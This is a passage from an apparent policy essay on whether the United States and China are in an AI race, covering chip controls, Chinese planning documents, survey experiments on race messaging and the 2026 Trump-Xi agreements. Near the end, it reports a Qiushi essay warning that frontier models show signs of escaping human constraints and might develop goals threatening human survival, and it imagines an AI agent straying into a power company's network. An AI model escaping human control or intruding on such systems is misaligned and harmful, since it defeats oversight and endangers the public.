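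The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Testing and risk assessments could burden small companies if the law applied to them. But only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait before using it, so the waiting rule would restrict the leaders most. Musk and Altman also run competing companies, and a slowdown wouldn't obviously help both of them and Anthropic. A proposal that benefits the company making it can still be sincere, or even wise.

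Trump's answer to the September appeal was also odd as an argument, because a country that is comfortably ahead can wait two or three months at less risk than one that is level or behind. His reply makes sense if he thought a few months could decide everything, which is the race belief in its strongest form, or if he did not want to regulate the companies and China was a convenient reason to give. In June he had accepted a short, voluntary review, whereas Amodei's plan was longer and compulsory, so the two decisions don't show which explanation is right. His real concern was probably speed if he would accept a compulsory rule that caused no delay, and compulsion if he would accept a long delay that was voluntary.

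A realist would have expected any president to be reluctant to slow down if he or she could not be sure that China would too. An offer from Beijing to accept the same limits, with some way to verify compliance, would therefore be a fairer test than another appeal from the companies.

All the outcomes in this tally could have happened without officials believing that the race had a finish line, although such a belief would make the refusal to slow down easier to understand.

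| Outcome | Explanation it favours | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on AI chips, 2022 | Power politics, with a belief about computing power extending the controls to AI chips | Expected gains, since American firms lost sales |
| Return of chip sales to China, 2025–26 | Expected gains and bargaining, with help from a new idea of winning | A race to AGI, since the sales help the other side |
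| Failure of the ban on state AI laws, 2025 | None of the three clearly | Expected gains, and the idea that talk of China always works |
| Delay and signing of the executive order, 2026 | None clearly | A race belief strong enough to rule out any review |
| Refusal to slow down, autumn 2026 | Race belief, power politics or dislike of regulation | The idea that the leading AI companies get what they ask for |

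## Does China act as if it were racing to superintelligence?

Trump gave China as his reason for refusing to slow American AI development in the autumn of 2026, so it matters whether China was racing to AGI. If Chinese leaders were not racing when people in Washington said they were, the claim was false at the time. If they then began to race because of what Americans said or did, it was a self-fulfilling prophecy. If they had been racing all along, the American belief was correct.

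"China" also covers people with different aims. The founder of an AI company may want AGI while the government wants better factories and the army wants better drones. Racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it, means making decisions mainly to reach AGI first. One of these groups could be racing in this sense while the others are not.

### What prompted the 2017 plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030 and to spread AI through the economy, society and national defence, including military command and equipment.

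Some of the best evidence about the military thinking of the time comes from a Lancaster University study, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*. The researchers searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title and found 140, published between 1988 and 2022. Most were written by military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. The researchers reviewed every article, more than 800,000 Chinese characters, and used software to record how often words appeared and which ones appeared next to "USA".

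The first article, in 1988, described American software for military decisions and called on China to feel "some sense of urgency". Hardly anyone wrote about the subject again until 2015. By then the US defence secretary had announced the Third Offset, a plan to counter Chinese and Russian military strength with better technology. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The White House published two reports on AI the same year, and many Chinese strategists took them as a sign that the US was making AI a national strategy. The State Council's plan followed within a year, and foreign analysts noticed that its goals and recommendations closely resembled those in the American reports.

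The United States appears in 90 of the 140 articles, and the writers mentioned it more often than all other countries combined. They treated it both as a rival to measure China against and as a model to copy. Most wanted China to catch up, and few wrote about overtaking. In 2016 Hu Xiaofeng, of the Chinese army's National Defence University, wrote of military AI that "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". That is close to the race belief, eight years before Aschenbrenner's essay, but Hu had no theory of superintelligence and was worried that a war might start before China was ready.

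American statements influenced Chinese military thinking, at least early on. The two White House reports imposed no restrictions, and Chinese strategists reacted to what they thought the reports revealed about American intentions, as Wendt would expect. But a realist can point out that AlphaGo demonstrated what the technology could do, and that the Third Offset was a real policy aimed partly at China. Chinese officers had reason to worry about both even if they didn't believe in an AI race.

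Some of the writers also stood to gain from the worry. One engineer at a state-owned defence electronics company warned that "being backward means being under the control of others" and called for vigorous research into military AI. American contractors said much the same to Congress. Li Hao and Du Yanbo thought that adopting AI hastily would bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but hardly anyone else in the sample urged caution. People who write about intelligent warfare probably already think it important, so the search terms would have missed many sceptics. The articles are public and don't give the army's official position.

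The study also ends in 2022, so it can't show how these writers reacted to the chip controls or to later American talk of superintelligence.

### "Explore" AGI, but storm the chip industry

Chinese leaders were worried about depending on foreign technology well before that talk began. In May 2018, weeks after the United States banned American companies from supplying ZTE, Xi Jinping told an audience of scientists that China could not get core technologies by asking for them, buying them or begging for them. That October he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China had to control the core technologies of AI itself.

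The government's main AI policy since 2025 has been the AI+ Initiative, which promotes the use of AI in science, industry, culture, public services and government. It is close to what Jeffrey Ding recommends.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, gives AI much more attention than the previous plan did. According to Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), it mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan. Chorzempa also finds striking similarities to Trump's AI Action Plan, since both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition. The Chinese plan refers to "fierce international competition" and uses military metaphors such as storming fortified positions.

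China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI in half a sentence. After listing technologies to encourage, it says that China should "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" (the translation used in Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first national policy document of any consequence to mention AGI.

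Even that depends on the translation, because the Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AGI or just "general-purpose AI". A commenter in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online discussion of the line, points out that Chinese AI plans have used the phrase since 2017, and there is a good argument that it meant just general-purpose AI then. Qian thinks the phrase can no longer be read that way, because the 2026 plan uses a separate term for general-purpose models in the next sentence. That seems right, but it only shows that officials now think of AGI as distinct from general-purpose models, not that they are in a hurry to get it.

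The plan does use urgent language in places. In Euclera's English translation, it promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Winning a race to AGI doesn't require biomanufacturing, so the government's aim seems more likely to be ending its dependence on foreign suppliers. The plan also promises a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but in a box about brain science, along with treatments for brain diseases.

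According to Janes, the plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare for the army, including autonomous weapons and networked information. These would be useful to China even if AGI never arrived, as the Pentagon's spending would be to the United States.

### Spending

In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were on course to spend more than three times as much as all of China was expected to spend on AI. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of China's 2024 chip fund in less than two months.

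The comparison makes China look less committed than it may be. State support there often takes the form of cheap credit. DigiChina contributor Paul Triolo notes that by the end of 2025 Chinese banks had lent 3.63 trillion yuan, roughly $500 billion, to small and medium-sized technology firms, though much of that has nothing to do with AI. According to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), the state's chip fund was also negotiating in May 2026 to lead a financing round for DeepSeek, in what would be its first public investment in a Chinese developer of language models.

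American export controls also make low spending hard to interpret. A government that wanted AGI but couldn't buy enough chips would look much like one that didn't want it. Suppose the chance of building no enormous computing cluster for AGI is 90% for an uninterested government and 80% for an eager one without chips. Seeing no such cluster then multiplies the odds that China is uninterested by only 1.125. These numbers are invented, but if the two chances are close, the lack of a Chinese Stargate is weak evidence of what Beijing wants.

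### The chips China turned down

Beijing's response when chips became available is more revealing. In August 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China again, but Beijing told Chinese developers not to buy it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, treats this refusal as one sign that China is less preoccupied with AGI than the United States is. If Chinese leaders had thought that AGI was two years away and that the winner would dominate the loser, they would probably have bought every chip they could get.

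The refusal has other explanations. The H20 is mainly useful for running finished models rather than training new ones, so China lost less by refusing it than it would have by refusing Nvidia's best chips. Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had also made buying it humiliating. Above all, each company that can't buy from Nvidia is a possible customer for a Chinese chip maker. A government that expected the race to last until 2035 might accept slower progress now in exchange for a chip supply that Washington could never cut off. So the refusal is good evidence that Beijing did not expect AGI very soon, but weaker evidence that it did not believe in a race.

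Chinese companies seem to have wanted American chips more than their government did. ByteDance and Tencent took H200s in 2026, after Sacks had said that China was rejecting them.

### Why many specialists think China is not racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke based their case on Chinese policy documents, advisers' doubts about AGI and the absence of a visible Manhattan Project-style effort. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh again contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

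Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, explains Chinese policy differently. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe a government torn since 2017 between growth and control. The balance has shifted depending on how strong its leaders thought China's technology and economy were. On this account, beliefs about China's position relative to other countries influence policy. But a government that cared above all about reaching superintelligence first would be unlikely to keep returning to controls that could slow its own companies.

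Kyle Chan, a guest on Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, has also examined why the two countries chose different AI strategies. Several influential people in China have defended the difference. Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies China's AI strategy, says getting AI to everyone matters more than chasing the "grand narrative" of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China wants AI to solve practical problems, while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human existence. Qian quotes both men and describes the government as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but has not organised its policy around it.

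Chinese companies also give away much of their work. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese commentary on AI rivalry and global governance, points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 all came out in 2026 with weights that anyone can download. Chinese researchers also publish many of their methods, usually in English. Letting American competitors study their best work would be an odd choice if being first to AGI decided everything.

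However, releasing models openly makes commercial sense for companies that are behind and want customers, and they could stop if they took the lead. Chorzempa notes that the Five-Year Plan does not stop companies such as Alibaba from keeping their models closed.

### Why it may be racing, or about to

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they want to build AGI, and they have described how. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2025 that the company was betting on mathematics and coding, ordinary language, and models that also handle images and sound as routes to AGI. Zhang Peng of Zhipu imagines a model that acts in the physical world and learns from the results. Alibaba's Wu Yongming expects AI to improve its own training data and design until its intelligence surpasses its original training.

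These statements deserve the same suspicion as American ones. Zhang was speaking shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public, when ambitious claims could help attract investors. But Qian found similar ideas among scientists at universities and state laboratories, who had no shares to sell. Many of them think that real intelligence needs a body, so they put more hope in robots than American developers do. This suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. Qian thinks the chip shortage, the government's interest in practical uses and sincere conviction probably developed together, which would make it very hard to separate belief from convenience in the Chinese view of AGI.

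A search for the word "AGI" in Chinese documents could also miss work that Americans would recognise as part of a race. In February 2026 the developer MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that discovered more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Neither described its work as AI improving itself, though the work looks much like the first steps of what American companies call recursive self-improvement. But any software company would like to automate programming, whether or not it is pursuing AGI.

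Talk of AGI and superintelligence became more common in China from the end of 2025. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a conversation on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence (Peng and Zeng, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, 2026). The same month, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next, where researchers from Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent also spoke (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). By November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet the leap beyond it to superintelligence. The winner's decisive advantage would come from that leap, so people could work hard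 on AGI without holding the race belief.

Scientists who believe in AGI have some access to the leadership. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who expects AGI to come from machines that act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session Xi chaired. Qian also finds the scientists' favourite phrases in the Five-Year Plan. The scientists may have persuaded officials, or officials may have borrowed their vocabulary for a policy about factories and an ageing workforce.

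After Kimi K3 was released, a contributor to The Wire China argued that Chinese laboratories were working at the frontier, and blamed the contrary view on analysts who had taken Beijing's interest in deployment as proof that it had no interest in AGI. The model was good, and Zhou cites a ranking that placed it fourth of 189. But capability is weak evidence of a race, because methods leak and companies copy each other. Before Kimi K3 came out, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, thought the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

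China might also have a secret programme. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what would happen if a Chinese company built a model as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos. In one of its three scenarios, outsiders only ever hear rumours of the model. But a secret programme would leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb partly because their physicists had stopped publishing about fission. Chinese AI researchers are still publishing. A large secret project would also need tens of thousands of chips, and others in China would notice the loss.

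On this evidence, the Chinese government was probably not racing to AGI in 2024, when Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission recommended that the US act as if it were or soon would be. Some Chinese companies did want AGI, but they had far less money than their American rivals and no crash programme supporting them. The government's aims are less certain by late 2026, though its published plans still look more like an effort to build industrial strength and independence than a race to AGI.

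### Did China react to American words or American restrictions?

If China does begin to race, American beliefs about a race will have been self-fulfilling only if they helped cause the change. China could have reacted to what Americans said about AI, to the restrictions they imposed, or to what the technology could do, as it did with AlphaGo.

China's policy of making chips at home is much older than the chip controls, as the state chip funds and Made in China 2025 show. The ban on ZTE had already made the policy more urgent by 2018. The controls therefore can't have started it, though they may have sped it up.

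China's earlier Five-Year Plan, published in 2021 before the controls, treated chips and AI as priorities within a familiar programme of modernisation. Triolo, in DigiChina, finds the 2026 plan sharper and more concerned with security, with an unprecedented emphasis on self-reliance. But the extra mentions of AI are poor evidence of a reaction to the controls, because ChatGPT also appeared between the two plans and most governments would have written more about AI in 2026 than in 2021 anyway.

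The plan's details are better evidence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, points to measures that only make sense if chips are scarce. The plan would pool computing power in a national network, stop local officials from building unneeded data centres, and move companies onto shared cloud services. China would have less reason to do this if it could buy as many Nvidia chips as it wanted. Its rate of cloud use is only about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States, because many state-owned companies and government agencies keep their computing on their own premises.

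The controls probably helped Chinese chip makers in a way that subsidies could not. The government can pay for a factory, but an AI company that can buy a better chip from Nvidia has little reason to choose a Chinese one. The controls stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, and Beijing then discouraged them from buying a weaker one. In 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model trained entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* calls it the first model of that size trained this way, and corrects reports that the latest DeepSeek and Zhipu models were too. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes China's adaptations to the controls as "increasingly durable", which suggests that lifting the controls would not simply reverse those adaptations.

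There is much less sign of a reaction to the race story itself. *A Costly Illusion of Control* (Cairo Review, 2025) says that officials in Beijing certainly know about the American idea of a decisive strategic advantage but have probably not worked out what it implies. When Trump started calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the change and "attaches importance" to it (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026). Beijing objected more strongly to American warnings about AI, calling some of them "fearmongering" and treating the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026).

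Chinese state media reacted angrily to the export controls. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. In March 2025 the state news agency Xinhua accused Washington of trying to strangle Chinese industry, and said DeepSeek had ended the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI. American officials took the same model as proof that the controls had loopholes and needed tightening. Chinese engineers were less triumphant than Xinhua, and pointed out online that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

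Sullivan's speech about keeping the largest possible lead came three weeks before the chip controls, and it could have made them more alarming to China even if it would have had little effect alone. A Chinese official who had read the speech would have had good reason to think that the controls were meant to keep China behind in general, not just to keep chips out of missiles.

The timing of events is unlikely to settle the question either. The congressional commission recommended a race to AGI in November 2024, and the Biden administration restricted China's access to fast memory chips in December. If Beijing changed its policy that winter, it could have been reacting to either. To show that American talk of a race influenced Beijing, researchers would need something like an internal Chinese document that cites the American pursuit of superintelligence as a reason for China to pursue it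 too.

### The Qiushi essay

Chinese leaders may come to fear superintelligence without wanting to race to it. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's essay on the global governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). Qing warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Eleven days later, Qiushi repeated the warning on its website in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

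In a July speech, before the essay appeared, Xi compared AI to a legendary fast horse that must run both quickly and steadily. Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary on the speech, added that without reins AI might become a wild horse that nobody could ride. By September, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

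Qing Yuan seems to take seriously the idea that very powerful AI could come soon, but says nothing about a decisive advantage for the winner. Qing Yuan also gives a reason to doubt there would be one, since a country can't dominate others with a superintelligence it can't control. Someone who accepted the whole argument would have less reason to race than a believer like Aschenbrenner. But fear of losing control could also make a government want to get there first because it trusts itself to be more careful than its rival, an argument some Americans already make.

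The essay doesn't call for slower development. It says that "individual countries" have damaged trust between the great powers, and made it harder to cooperate on military AI, by repeatedly imposing export controls and treating AI as a security matter. It suggests starting with less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings and public health. Beijing has complained about export controls for years, so the complaint may be sincere or just convenient. Some readers took the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

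Four days after the essay appeared, and a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting was short and added little detail, so it is not yet clear whether the fear expressed in the essay has changed what the Chinese government is prepared to do.

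## Would changing the story change the competition?

Many people who think the race story is dangerous want to replace it with a better one. Whether that would help depends on what causes the competition, and each explanation implies a different remedy.

### What each explanation recommends

If belief in an AI race drives policy, the remedy is to correct that belief. Someone would have to show American officials that China's government has focused on factories and self-reliance rather than on reaching AGI first, and offer them another way to see the two countries, perhaps as rivals that share a dangerous technology.

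Teaching people more about AI might not make them less worried about China leading. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), Americans who knew more about AI thought it more important for their country to lead, but they were neither more nor less worried than others about China leading. RAND infers that this worry comes from people's views of China in general.

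A government could also change its mind about how much winning the AI race is worth without changing its view of China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence as they come to expect more harm from uncontrolled AI. Suppose a government values winning with a superintelligence it controls at 10, winning and then losing control at −40, and mutual restraint at 3. Even if it were certain to win, it would prefer mutual restraint unless it put its chance of keeping control above 86%. The paper accepts that growing concern doesn't necessarily change policy. In 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of catastrophic risks from frontier AI in the Bletchley Declaration, but the United States and China both continued to develop it.

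Realists would say that promises of restraint are worth little unless each side can verify that the other is keeping them. The inspections needn't be perfect. Suppose a government would gain 10 units from breaking a limit in secret and lose 30 if caught. On average, it would benefit from cheating only if the chance of being caught were below 25%. But a government that expects the winner of the race to dominate the world might value successful cheating at 270, and inspectors would then need a 90% chance of catching it to deter it. So belief in a race makes arms control harder even if realists are right about where the rivalry comes from, and weakening that belief could make imperfect inspections good enough.

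The two sides would also need something they could inspect safely. Limits on the size of data centres would be easier to check than limits on what runs inside them, but they would restrict civilian as well as military work, and companies in both countries would object. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union, while still enemies, worked together to prevent accidental nuclear war, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and limit chemical and biological weapons.

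If profit explains the policy, the remedy is to change what is profitable. Suppose a company can earn an extra $400 million by releasing a model three months early, but the hurry adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost other people $60 billion. The expected harm is $600 million, which the company can ignore if it doesn't have to pay. If the law made it liable for all the harm, waiting would be more profitable, provided the company could pay. A company worth only $20 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss would be $200 million, and it would still release early unless the law also made it buy insurance.

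Governments have other ways to change the payoffs. They could buy AI only from companies that accept outside testing, or attach the same condition to cheap loans and fast permits for data centres. Making companies disclose their lobbying wouldn't change their profits, but officials and voters would learn who had paid for a warning about China. Disclosure helps only if they don't already know this and would trust the warning less once they did.

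A legislature would have to pass most of these measures, and the companies would tell legislators that the measures help China. So even people who think profit explains the policy may need to weaken the race story first.

If belief started a policy and interests now sustain it, changing the policy means changing both. A president who stopped believing in the race would still face the suppliers, agencies and senators who depend on the programmes it created. The government could offer them other work, such as adapting AI for hospitals instead of building a crash programme. Better still, Congress could give such programmes an expiry date at the start, so that supporters would need a new vote to keep them. Where either belief or interest is enough to sustain a policy, changing only one will seem to have failed until the other changes too.

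### Two attempts to tell it differently

In the Cambridge anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026) ask where the arms-race metaphor came from, what it leaves out and what could replace it. The contributors, none of whom holds office in Washington or Beijing, include the historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman, the economist Diane Coyle, the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono and the two special envoys for the AI summit in Paris.

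That limits what the book can do directly, but it could still help a senator who already doubts the race story. Krebs and Jackson argue that politicians give way when they can't think of a reply their audience would accept. If they are right, the book could supply such replies. Five months is too little time for this effect to show up in legislation.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing makes a similar case from the Chinese side. Xiao argues that the race story rewards speed over safety, encourages each government to mistake the other's precautions for attacks, and hides how much the two countries still depend on the same supply chains, researchers and open-source software.

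Xiao's most distinctive argument is that officials who already believed they were in a race would be more likely to mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. If a Chinese company's AI agent strayed into an American power company's network, for example, officials might have very little time to decide whether Beijing had sent it.

Xiao's essay proposes managing risks separately from the competition over capabilities, starting with small steps: exchanges on how to test models for safety, joint exercises that simulate accidents, agreement on terms, and a way to communicate about incidents. Xiao doesn't ask either country to stop competing, and thinks a grand bargain may be unrealistic. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, written before a visit by Trump, Xiao calls safety one of the few areas where meaningful cooperation is still possible.

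The separation would be hard to maintain. A test of whether a model can break into a power grid is a safety test, but it also measures how good a weapon the model would make. China would also gain if Xiao's argument persuaded Americans to relax chip controls. Neither point makes Xiao wrong about accidents, which could hurt both countries whoever was ahead.

### What happens when people hear about a race?

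Researchers have run a few randomized experiments on messages of this kind. All of them tested members of the public, and none tested officials.

The most direct one comes from Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. According to the survey's *Appendix C*, 2,000 Americans took part, which makes about 500 in each of four groups. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others read a short news article, which took one of three lines:

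- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase that risk, and people should use AI for the good of all humanity, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking.

All four groups then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China even if it had to give up some advantages.

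The articles made little difference, except for Musk's warning, which reduced agreement with more military investment by 27% but had no comparable effect on support for cooperation. Hawking's article gave the same warning about war and had no clear effect on either answer, so the result may have been related to Musk or to chance. Three articles and two statements made six comparisons. Even if none of the articles had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one apparent effect about 26% of the time.

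The experiment also can't show how people would have answered if they had never heard the race story, because even the comparison group had just read that an arms race was beginning. It tested whether people who had heard the story would respond to a further message.

Many respondents saw no conflict between cooperating with China and investing more in military AI. The correlation between support for the two policies was only −0.05, so a respondent's view on one barely predicted their view on the other. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that a message might work better if it explained how military investment makes cooperation less likely.

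Hearing about a rival seems to matter more when the question concerns weapons. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons for use in war and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% if another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The 14-point rise is large, but it comes from a follow-up question to the same people, not a comparison of randomly assigned groups. Because the follow-up asked them to assume that a rival was building the weapons, it shows what people think should be done if there is a race, not whether the story persuades them that there is one.

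Who owns a technology may also matter. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu described a technology to 199 Americans, randomly varied its sophistication and country of origin, and asked whether the government should encourage or restrict its use. For advanced technology, the average score was 3.5 when the owner was American and 2.6 when it was a competitor. The gap is about four-fifths of a standard deviation. That would be a big effect if it replicated, but this was a small pilot for a planned study of 2,200 people in each country.

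The story can also mobilise people in China. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded some Chinese internet users of the AI competition with the United States and reminded others of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders made people more willing to share their data with private companies, especially men and people with a college education. The researchers think nationalism is the likely reason. Chinese AI companies need data, so American talk of a race could help them a little if it reaches their customers.

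### Voters may not need much persuading

Ordinary polls show that most Americans want their country both to lead in AI and to regulate it. In the RAND survey, 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), another paper on the same survey, reports that 78% gave a score that high to monitoring the most capable systems. When respondents were asked whom they would trust to run such systems, the most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who chose an institution picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the American government or private companies, but they weren't clearly less likely to choose a multinational body.

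When pollsters make people choose between AI safety and faster progress, people often choose safety. In April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Respondents to the survey in CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) were receptive to the argument that regulation harms innovation, but majorities in both parties still supported all five regulations the survey covered. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found support for regulation highest in China, Britain and the United States.

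If voters already accept this trade-off, persuading more of them may not change much. Showing politicians the polls might do more than another public campaign, because a senator who drops a licensing bill for fear of looking soft on China may be wrong about what voters think. But few people choose a candidate because of AI policy, and a few companies with strong opinions can easily prevail over a majority that cares only a little.

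### Softer words in the autumn of 2026

Researchers cannot randomly assign presidents to experimental groups, but in 2026 the American and Chinese governments began to talk about AI in friendlier terms. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed.

The United States and China reached further agreements in Washington in September, which the White House published in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about AI's risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. According to the White House, they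 also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications.

The channel and the shared vocabulary resemble two of Xiao's small steps, but hotlines are an old idea, and possibly no one in either government had read the essay. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

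Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, describing their agreement on military AI, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but also that it should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A drone that chose a single target by itself would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

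### A chip rule four days before Shenzhen

American policy did not soften along with the language. On 15 November the Commerce Department's export control office issued a rule to stop companies from getting round the chip controls by renting computing power abroad. A Chinese developer that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can still use them over the internet through a data centre in another country. The rule restricts sales to such data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) identifies China as the target.

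The official notice was titled *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Within two months, the name that Washington and Beijing had agreed to share was in the title of a rule to keep the technology from China. According to the notice, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent had worked on the incident channel in the talks before the September summit.

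Bessent saw no contradiction, and said the promise about military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Bloomberg.

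Much the same had happened in May, when, around the time of the Beijing summit, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese satellite-imagery firms and the White House issued a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026).

A realist would expect this combination. Rivals can cooperate when neither loses power by it, and both sides give up little by making the promise about military decisions. Generals have their own reasons to want control of their weapons, and an outsider can't easily check whether a person approved a strike. Biden and Xi made a similar commitment about nuclear launches in late 2024, and the rivalry continued. The promise is also popular. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including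 the United States and China, in which fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in every country.

These months do not prove, though, that a different story would change nothing. Trump and Bessent spoke more warmly about Xi, but they still talked about a race in which the United States had to stay ahead. The autumn was therefore a test of friendlier language rather than of a new understanding of the competition.

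The rule may also have been under way before the tone changed. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* called it long awaited and suggested it could help the department answer its critics. Huang's resignation from Nvidia that autumn, over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, had made chip sales to China an awkward subject in Washington. These domestic pressures would have favoured a stricter rule regardless of how warmly the two presidents spoke.

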